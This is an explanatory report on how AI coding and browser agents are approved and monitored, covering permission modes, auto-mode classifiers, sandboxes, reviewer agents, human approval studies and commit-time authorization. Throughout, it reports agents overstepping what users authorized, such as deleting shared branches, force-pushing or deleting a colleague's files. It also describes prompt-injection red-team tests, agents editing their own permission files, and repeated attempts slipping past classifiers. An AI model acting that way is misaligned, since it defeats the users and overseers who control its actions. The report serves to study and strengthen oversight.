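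The argument gives less reason to avoid AI checkers altogether. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) proposes judging an AI by what it adds to a person's work. People's attention fades, they overlook things in plain sight, and they get used to small violations. An AI that makes many mistakes can still catch some of these failures if its own mistakes are different.

By the formula, a less accurate checker can add more protection than a more accurate one if its failures are independent of the first person's. Suppose a person misses 10% of bad actions and an AI checker misses 40%. If their failures are independent, 4% of bad actions get past both. If the second checker is instead a person who also misses 10%, and a shared cause makes both people miss the same 5% of bad actions, 5.3% get past both. But if a shared cause also makes the AI and the first person miss the same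 5%, 6.8% get past that pair, and the second person is the better choice.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* expects a person and a machine to overlap less than two machines do, but says the overlap must be measured for each pair. It also says a badly organized review can easily destroy their independence. For instance, if the person reads only a summary written by the agent, a mistake in the summary can mislead both of them.

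## Who decides what an AI agent may do without asking?

In most current AI agents, a setting determines whether a person, a second model or nobody checks a tool call before it takes effect. The company that makes the agent picks the default setting, an administrator at the user's organization can disallow some options, and the user chooses among the rest.

### Six ways of giving permission

A *sandbox* is an isolated workspace in which the operating system limits which files a program can change and whether it can reach the network. The sandbox row in this table describes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The other rows describe Claude Code and are based on Anthropic's documentation.

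| Arrangement | Who approves an action | Who can change the arrangement | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The user, just before it runs | The user, at any time | Only if the user approves an edit to its settings |
| Standing allow rule | The user, once for a whole pattern of commands | The user, but an administrator's deny rule wins | Only if the user approves an edit to its settings |
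| Approved plan | The user, once for the plan | The user | Normally no; it proposes a plan and waits |
| Sandbox | Nobody inside it; a person or a reviewing model for anything outside | The user, within an administrator's limits | No, but it can ask to go outside |
| Automatic checker | A second model | The user; an administrator can turn it off | Only if the checker allows an edit to its settings |
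| No checks | Nobody, with a few exceptions | The user, when starting the session; an administrator can forbid it | Partly; it can normally edit the files that hold its permission rules |

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A plain "yes" approves one action, but the prompt can also offer broader approvals. In an example from Anthropic's guide to permission rules, the agent asks to run a project's tests. The user can approve that one command, approve it and stop being asked about similar ones, or approve it and switch the whole session to auto mode. A user who only wants to get past one prompt can easily end up letting the agent take many later actions without asking.

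Choosing "Don't ask again" creates a standing allow rule. For a shell command, the rule applies to every later session in the same repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their history. It resembles a standing weapons-free order for one class of commands, because the user gives permission before anyone knows which command will come up. A commander can limit weapons free to one valley for two hours, but a saved allow rule lasts until somebody removes it. A rule that covers one test command does little harm, but a rule that covers any program written in Python allows nearly anything a program can do.

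Deny rules take priority over allow rules, but both match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a deny rule is not a security boundary around a program, since an agent can run the same program with a differently written command. A sandbox restricts what a command can do, so its wording matters much less.

When a user approves an agent's plan, they also set the mode, which determines which later actions need approval, whatever the plan contained. They can approve the plan and start auto mode, or approve it and have the agent keep asking about each edit. A user who read the plan carefully may not have thought much about the mode.

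### Can an agent give itself more permission?

The program around the model enforces the permission rules, so an agent can't loosen them just by deciding that an action should be allowed. But it might still edit the files that store them. Claude Code therefore treats its settings folder as protected. A write there prompts the user in Manual mode and goes to the permission classifier in auto mode. Codex makes its own configuration folder in the workspace read-only.

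A project's files can't turn off the checks on their own either. Claude Code ignores any project setting that would start a session in auto mode or with no checks. It also ignores classifier rules in project files. Anthropic explains that a downloaded repository could otherwise insert its own allow rules.

These protections have a gap when a user starts an interactive terminal session with the no-checks mode available, because plan mode then no longer blocks edits. Claude is still told to plan without editing, but any edit it attempts goes through without a prompt. The user sees the same "plan mode" label either way, so the label doesn't show whether edits are blocked or Claude has only been told not to make them.

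### How auto mode sorts actions

In auto mode, a permission classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic describes three tiers of action, and most actions never reach the classifier:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match a user's narrow allow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since the user can review them in the project's history. Protected files are an exception.
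3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the starting of other agents.

Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, then restores them when the user leaves the mode. Without this step, the commands most able to cause damage would skip the classifier. Narrow rules still apply, and one can allow a destructive variant of a command that the rule's author didn't foresee. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, including most of those that narrow rules would otherwise let skip it.

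The classifier, by default Claude Sonnet 5, receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because they can contain text that an attacker wrote. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attempt to hijack it.

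Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorized. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it caught the most overeager actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. One drawback of the chosen version is that when the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

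This filtering removes one way for the agent and its checker to fail together, because a hidden instruction on a web page doesn't reach both of them. But both are Claude models, so they may share blind spots. If Sonnet 5 isn't available, the fallback checker is usually the same model that runs the session, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The documentation describes the filtering for checks that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions Anthropic's servers now do the review instead, and that review may work differently.

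### Two stages that must both object

The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no filter that is biased toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Auto mode blocks the action only if both stages flag it.

This is the reverse of the two-person rule, under which one refusal is enough, so the errors combine differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the quick filter misses 5% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The slower check then clears 10% of the dangerous actions it sees and 95% of the harmless ones. Together they miss

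5% + 95% × 10% = 14.5%

of dangerous actions, but they block only

10% × 5% = 0.5%

of harmless ones. The slower check can't catch anything that the filter missed. It makes the agent far less annoying to use, at some cost in safety.

### What auto mode blocks

In March 2026 the default list had more than twenty block rules, in four groups:

- *Destroying or leaking data*, such as mass deletion of cloud storage.
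- *Weakening security*, such as turning off logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- *Trusting strangers*, such as running code from an unknown source or searching for passwords to use.
- *Avoiding review or affecting other people*, such as releasing software to customers or changing shared systems.

By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the shared repositories linked to it when the session started. It treats any repository the agent links later as external, so the agent can't make a repository trusted by linking it.

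Anthropic ranks the rules in four levels. "Hard deny" rules block an action no matter what the user wants. "Soft deny" rules come next, and they block an action unless an allow rule makes an exception or the user directly asks for that exact action.

The built-in hard deny blocks data exfiltration, or sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, a user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An organization can add its own hard denies, but if its new list omits the defaults, the built-in hard deny no longer applies.

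A developer's personal allow rule can override a soft deny that the organization set. To forbid something firmly, an administrator needs a hard deny or an ordinary deny rule in settings that the organization manages.

A user can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have looked at it. The classifier enforces the limit until the user lifts it, even if the agent believes the user has already looked. But the limit exists only as a message, so it can be lost when Claude Code condenses old messages to save space in a long session.

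### "Clean up old branches"

In one case from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehavior, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a project, and it can exist on the user's computer, on a shared server or both. Claude listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select which ones to remove, and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, listing the branches would go ahead because it changes nothing. The delete command would go to the classifier, which would receive the user's four words and the command, but not the list of branches or the agent's reasons for thinking they were old. Deleting shared branches is destructive and hard to undo, so it matches a block rule, and no standard exception covers it. Clear intent from the user could still allow it, but the request was vague and may have meant only the branches on the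 user's own machine. The classifier would therefore block the command.

The agent would then receive the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. It might delete only local branches, or show the user a list and ask. If the user answered "you can delete branches", the block would probably stay, because Anthropic requires the user to name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous when approving it. If the user named two branches on the server, the agent could delete those two. A later deletion would need a new approval unless the user had said that this one also covered future deletions.

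The Patriot tactical director who ordered launchers to ready may not have intended what the battery did. Auto mode is designed to prevent this kind of mistake by interpreting orders narrowly, but it doesn't always succeed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague or earlier remark as consent.

### When the classifier keeps blocking, or nobody answers

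Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action they're asked about. Users can't change either limit.

The limit matters because an agent that keeps trying may eventually succeed. If the classifier missed 10% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 27% after three attempts and 88% after twenty. Repeated attempts probably aren't independent, since a classifier that blocked a command once will tend to block it again. But if the agent varies its approach, its attempts are closer to independent.

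The limit has become weaker for unattended runs, which have no user to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run once the run reached the limit. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also removes the last check that would stop an agent that keeps going wrong.

If nobody answers a request for approval, these systems generally block the action. An unattended run that starts in Manual mode denies any call that needs approval, unless someone approved it beforehand. Even with checks turned off, a terminal session normally asks before deleting something like the user's home folder, and denies the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes. A Patriot battery gains authority to fire when it loses communications, whereas an agent that can't reach its approver has to wait or do something else. Blocking by default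 makes sense for software because a delayed edit rarely leads to a death.

### Codex starts with a sandbox

Codex separates what the agent can do from when it must ask. By default, the sandbox lets the agent change files only in the current workspace and blocks its commands from accessing the network. The agent can act within those limits without approval. To go beyond them, it has to ask, and by default the user decides whether to allow it.

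A user can let a second agent give those answers instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or the list of actions that need approval. The reviewer rates each action's risk and may approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them. It approves high-risk actions only with enough authorization from the user, and refuses critical ones. After three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, Codex stops the agent's current turn.

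OpenAI separates the agent from the reviewer that approves its actions because an agent rewarded for finishing a task may treat an approval as "just another obstacle to overcome". The reviewer has no task to finish. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it also receives tool results and the messages the agent shows the user. It can therefore check whether a job number came from a real list, but text planted in that list could also reach the reviewer.

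In this mode, the user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of refusal. In those cases, the user has less authority than the organization that wrote the policy.

Codex's cloud version has an even stricter separation. It makes passwords and other secrets available while it sets up the workspace, then removes them before the agent starts, so the agent can't misuse them however it interprets its instructions. The sandbox protects the user's own work less, because an agent could still ruin a day's unsaved changes inside the workspace without a reviewer seeing the command first.

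OpenAI also restricts its own employees. Its *Running Codex safely* describes company settings that turn on the reviewing agent and prevent employees from running Codex without a sandbox.

### Agents that shop and send messages

A folder boundary is much less useful for an agent that works through websites and apps, where the same click tool can open a menu or spend $500. OpenAI designed Operator, a browser agent it released in January 2025, to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email. This puts the question at the right moment, but it relies on the agent to recognize that moment, so approval isn't really separate from the choice of action.

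Newer products add checks outside the agent. When Codex operates apps on a user's desktop, it asks the user for access to an app, even if a reviewing agent handles other approvals. The reviewing agent can decide whether Codex may visit a new website. Both decisions concern where the agent may work, so they are closer to arming a system than to approving a particular purchase.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer. Users connect apps, decide what a dot may do on its own, and can write custom rules. A separate check runs before the dot acts. Standing permission matters more here than in a coding session because an always-on agent may act while its user is asleep.

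### Sorting actions by consequence

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, advises customers to sort an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* has three tiers:

- *Autonomous*: low-risk, reversible actions go ahead.
- *Notify*: medium-risk actions go ahead, and an operator learns about them.
- *Approve*: high-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person.

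A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers. The notify tier resembles decentralized control in air defense, where headquarters watches and steps in only when necessary. This tier protects people only if someone reads the notice in time to undo the action.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is stricter. It lets an agent read freely but calls for a person to approve even low-risk changes, with tougher approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If a company followed this advice literally, its reviewers could soon be approving everything out of habit, a risk the document warns about.

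AWS also disagrees with Anthropic and OpenAI about what should sort the actions. It argues that a language model exposed to the same untrusted text as the request can't be the authority on risk, because an attacker could manipulate it into labeling a dangerous request as harmless. AWS would have fixed rules decide, with a model's assessment as an optional addition. Claude Code's classifier partly meets this objection because it doesn't see tool results, but the Codex reviewer does. However, fixed rules can detect a deletion but can't determine whether "clean up old branches" was meant to authorize it.

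The companies also give their reviewers different information. AWS wants a human reviewer to see the agent's reasoning, because a command may be hard to judge on its own. Anthropic hides that reasoning from its classifier, because it may be persuasive but misleading. It could mislead a person too, so an approval screen might show the action and its likely effects before the agent's reasons for it.

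AWS recommends tying each standing approval to a particular command, type of input or resource, and making it revocable. It advises against approving all future actions of one type, because this removes human oversight from all of them. By that standard, many of the allow rules that coding agents accept are too broad.

### How the defaults moved in 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode in March 2026 as a research preview that Team customers could turn on. By default, Claude Code still asked before every file edit and shell command.

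On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise and cloud customers still had to opt in. Anthropic based the change on its own tests, in which auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure. In current versions of Claude Code, auto mode is the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, except for organizations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law, which still start in Manual mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

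The rules inside auto mode changed as well. In March it blocked an agent from sending changes directly to a project's main branch. It now allows this by default, though it still checks what the changes contain. A user who chose auto mode in the spring could therefore be giving the agent more permission by winter without having changed a setting. In air defense under weapons tight, whoever writes the criteria for "hostile" holds part of the arming authority. Anthropic similarly holds part of the authority over what an agent may do when it edits the default rules.

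OpenAI made it easier to hand approvals to a model but didn't make that the default. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a Codex release in August added a launch option that sends approval requests to the reviewing agent. Later that month, OpenAI finished removing a popular shortcut that ran Codex in its sandbox with no approval prompts, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026).

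GitHub, which hosts software projects, was more cautious about letting a model approve other people's work than Anthropic was with auto mode. According to *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), GitHub's Copilot assistant can approve proposed code changes, but only after an organization turns the feature on. Anthropic asked some existing users whether they wanted to switch, but it switched people who had never chosen a mode and showed them a notice.

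## How well do people and automatic checkers catch dangerous actions?

In studies published in 2026, people caught between 14% and 76% of unsafe actions by AI agents, and automatic checkers caught between 7% and 94%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as unsafe. The 14% figure comes from an experiment that Anthropic used to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

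### One planted command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

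The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the overlap follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
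| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A human second check would have added little here. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. Adding their check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, people would have caught 13.6% of those 116, or about 16. Their failures were therefore linked, as in the formula for two-person checks, perhaps because the danger in some commands was harder for both to detect.

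Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but differences between testers could also explain part of it if those who clicked through prompts fastest were also the ones who had seen 50 by the time the planted command appeared.

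Anthropic makes the classifier and commissioned the study, so it had an interest in the result. The "clearly dangerous" commands probably resemble those that auto mode's block rules already cover. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them.

That last point could matter a lot. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Nine experiments found the bias. The four that didn't had all given experts tasks that fit their jobs. Three of the nine had done the same, and their evidence for the bias was much weaker. So an engineer guarding a live database might well catch more than 13.6%.

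Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or every tester reads one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could find the careful people and have them do the approving, but this wouldn't help in the second case because all testers would be equally careful.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

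### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's spring figures and 97% in August. Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in a thousand were dangerous.

Many users turn off some or all of the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

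For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Fewer than half (47.7%) believed they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves favorably in surveys like this, so the real figures are probably worse.

Developers who carefully check the code an agent writes don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions, even though reviewing the finished code can't undo a deleted database or a leaked password. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully checked most or all of an agent's code and 67% among everyone else.

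Developers who knew about the danger weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless, so some other difference between the groups presumably explains the gap.

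*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files, and traces 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

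### Do people read plans more carefully?

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more. If so, companies should ask users to approve plans instead of single commands.

But a plan gives its reader far more to disagree with. Suppose a user objects to any single step 3% of the time and rejects a plan if they object to any part of it. A plan with 16 independent steps would then be rejected with probability

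1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%,

with no more attention to each step than before.

Many of the objections are also likely to be about taste or direction. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent works, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% said its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users approve many commands without reading them. A user who rejects a plan because they wanted a different database has at least read it, but they might still have missed a step that deletes the backups.

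Researchers could find out whether people catch dangers in plans by planting one dangerous step in each of many plans, as Anthropic did with single commands, and counting how often people object to that step. Until then, the 39% is good evidence that people engage with plans but weak evidence that they catch dangers in them.

### Would clearer or fewer prompts help?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested clearer prompts on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one, the user had said to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asked to send an approved person a file that it had secretly filled with raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

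| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

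Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organizing them added another 8 percentage points, but the uncertainty range includes no effect. Even with the best prompt, people approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, although their task was to judge requests and half of those they saw were unsafe. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes.

In one study, showing people fewer prompts did not help them catch more of an agent's excessive actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who were asked about all 18 actions let through 40% of those seven. A second group was asked only about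 10 actions selected by a model, which included all seven excessive ones, and let through 46% of the seven.

A third group set rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, though Yan's experiment wasn't designed to find the reason. Some of the actions were also mild, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved.

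How often dangerous commands appear may matter more to whether people catch them than how many prompts people review. Alex Wauters built a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands are threats, and over some 409,000 decisions the average player missed one threat in three (Wauters, 2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*). Anthropic's testers did far worse when one dangerous command was hidden among many harmless ones. Rarity is only one possible reason for the difference, because the players also knew they were looking for threats.

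People seem to become more alert after seeing a failure, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They fixed 12 of 24 when the task just before had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if people become less alert after one correct task, they won't stay alert through 50 harmless prompts.

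A company also can't rely on an approver's confidence to judge when an approval might be wrong. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Effort may explain some of these results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. Refusing an agent's command usually takes extra work too, because the user must then find another way to finish the job.

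### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic found in the spring that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped what the user had authorized. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

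The classifier's quick first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of those cases, but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to cut false alarms about twentyfold. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the two stages together missed 5.7%.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, then looked for weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement could have come from tuning to the shared examples, but Apollo also kept a set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the updated classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

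A second outside test is weaker evidence for the classifier than its perfect result suggests. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode by planting instructions in material the models read, and never succeeded. But with all checks off, only 0.09% of such attempts worked against Anthropic's latest models, so almost all of the attacks would have failed without the classifier.

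The figures are much worse for tasks that researchers made ambiguous on purpose. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets or level of risk were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because edits to project files skip its classifier, and these made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

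### Consent that covers too much

The classifier's usual mistake is to interpret the user's consent too broadly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the project's earlier history. The classifier treats the user's remark as permission to do this. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change made its performance worse overall.

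One way around this is for the user to state more fully what the agent may do. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Ji and colleagues' tasks on three products and recorded 143 actions that went beyond the permitted targets. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range, and the agent set out to delete a colleague's files as well. In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

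The researchers then added a sentence or so stating which environment, owner and component the permission covered, and had each product's checker judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
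| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which is unusual because a stricter checker normally misses fewer dangerous actions but blocks more safe ones. Giving Claude Code's checker a more capable model did not achieve the same improvement. Misses dropped from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

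Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 complete reruns with the added sentences, no agent proposed an action outside its limits. Most of the benefit may therefore come from agents proposing fewer such actions, before any checker is involved.

Some forbidden actions were still approved even when the limits were clear. In one run, the Codex reviewer rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorized. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the harm looked small or reversible, though a person whose files were deleted might consider the harm greater.

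Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. Real users will forget things, and nobody has tested how well a partly correct statement works. The original misses also may not have been errors, since a checker can't enforce a rule it was never given. But the person who made the request usually knows whether they meant a colleague's files, which gives them an advantage over a classifier. Anthropic's study could not measure this advantage because its commands were plainly dangerous whatever the user wanted.

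### Filtering before a person looks

A company could combine the two by letting the classifier screen every action and sending only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. The true rate is unknown and surely varies with the work. With the 89% catch rate from the tester study and the 0.4% false-block rate from ordinary use, the classifier flags

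10 × 0.89 + 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 8.9 + 40 ≈ 49

actions, of which about 9 are dangerous. The person reads 49 requests instead of 10,000, and the share of dangerous ones rises from 0.1% to 18%. About one dangerous action gets past the classifier, and the person never sees it.

This works only if the classifier flags dangerous actions much more often than harmless ones. Here it flags them about 220 times as often (0.89/0.004). The other studies give different results for the same 10,000 actions:

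| Error rates from | Requests sent to a person | Dangerous ones among them | Dangerous ones let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tester study and ordinary use | 49 | 9 | 1 |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | About 3,190 | 3 | 7 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code with scope stated | About 209 | 9 | 1 |

On Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, the classifier flagged acceptable actions slightly more often than unacceptable ones, so filtering only removed actions at random. Most real work is surely less ambiguous, but a company that wants this arrangement to work should probably start by stating what its agents may access or change.

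Shorter queues should also tire reviewers less. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending them more actions can make the whole system less safe. Although this result doesn't come from observing people, it is consistent with the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers.

A person who reviews the actions a classifier has blocked can still make things worse. If the blocks were final, about 1 of the 10 dangerous actions would get through. If the person can overrule them and misses one threat in three, as the players of Wauters's game did, they will release about 3 of the 9 dangerous actions in the queue, so about 4 will get through in total. They can also approve some of the 40 harmless actions that the classifier stopped. Knowing that a classifier had flagged each request might make them more careful than the players were, although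 Yan's participants approved 46% of the excessive actions even when those made up 7 of their 10 prompts.

Someone would have to read the other 9,951 actions to catch the dangerous ones the classifier misses. At the 5% rate from the tester study, a reviewer would stop about one more dangerous action for every 175,000 actions read.

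## How can an approval be tied to what is then carried out?

Even someone who reads every request carefully can end up causing something they never approved. Three things can go wrong between the yes and its result:

- *The act differs from what the approver saw.* A user approves an email to a manager, and the agent also sends a blind copy to a stranger.
- *Something changes before the act.* A manager approves a software release and then withdraws the approval. The release goes out anyway, because the agent read the approval earlier.
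- *Several permitted acts add up to a forbidden one.* An agent may pay up to $100 without asking, and it makes thirty payments of $90 to the same account.

Tying an approval to the exact effect would stop the blind copy but not the thirty payments. It would stop the release only if someone also checked that the approval was still valid.

### Approvals that covered the wrong act

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products (OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code). In 12, the product carried out something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval was given. For example, permission to run a command on one machine also counted on another. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script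 or a stricter policy.

Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each flaw is across the industry, but they do show that both flaws have occurred in released products. Each fix added a check on one particular fact, so the fixes don't establish what a complete set of checks would contain.

### Five checks at the moment of the change

Santos-Grueiro's answer is *commit-time authorization*. The service that makes a lasting change checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible step as the change itself. Suppose a manager has approved closing support ticket 42, which was at version 7 at the time. When the agent asks to close it, the ticket service checks five things:

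1. *A live grant.* Is there an approval for this exact change that nobody has withdrawn?
2. *Current premises.* Do the facts behind the approval still hold? Here, is the ticket still at version 7?
3. *Ready dependencies.* Has everything that had to happen first, such as a colleague's review, finished?
4. *Exact-effect binding.* Does the request match the approval in its target, operation and content? An approval for ticket 42 doesn't cover ticket 99.
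5. *An eligible path.* Is this part of the agent's job still active, or has someone canceled or replaced it?

The grant and binding checks are always required, and each service's policy sets which other checks apply. If the agent holds several approvals, one that passes every applicable check is enough.

A single approval has to pass every check, so it is not enough for different approvals to pass different checks. Suppose a customer adds a message to the ticket, which makes it version 8. A second manager approves closing version 8 and then withdraws that approval, while the first manager's approval of version 7 still stands. A service that checked each item separately would find a live approval (the first manager's) and a current version (from the second manager's), and would close the ticket, even though nobody who has seen the customer's message still wants it closed.

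The timing of the check matters as much as the list. Santos-Grueiro compared several ways of checking approvals in 300 test requests. A service that checked only the ticket's version missed every withdrawn approval. Looking up the approval again shortly before the change caught earlier withdrawals but missed any that came between the lookup and the change, while only the full design caught both kinds.

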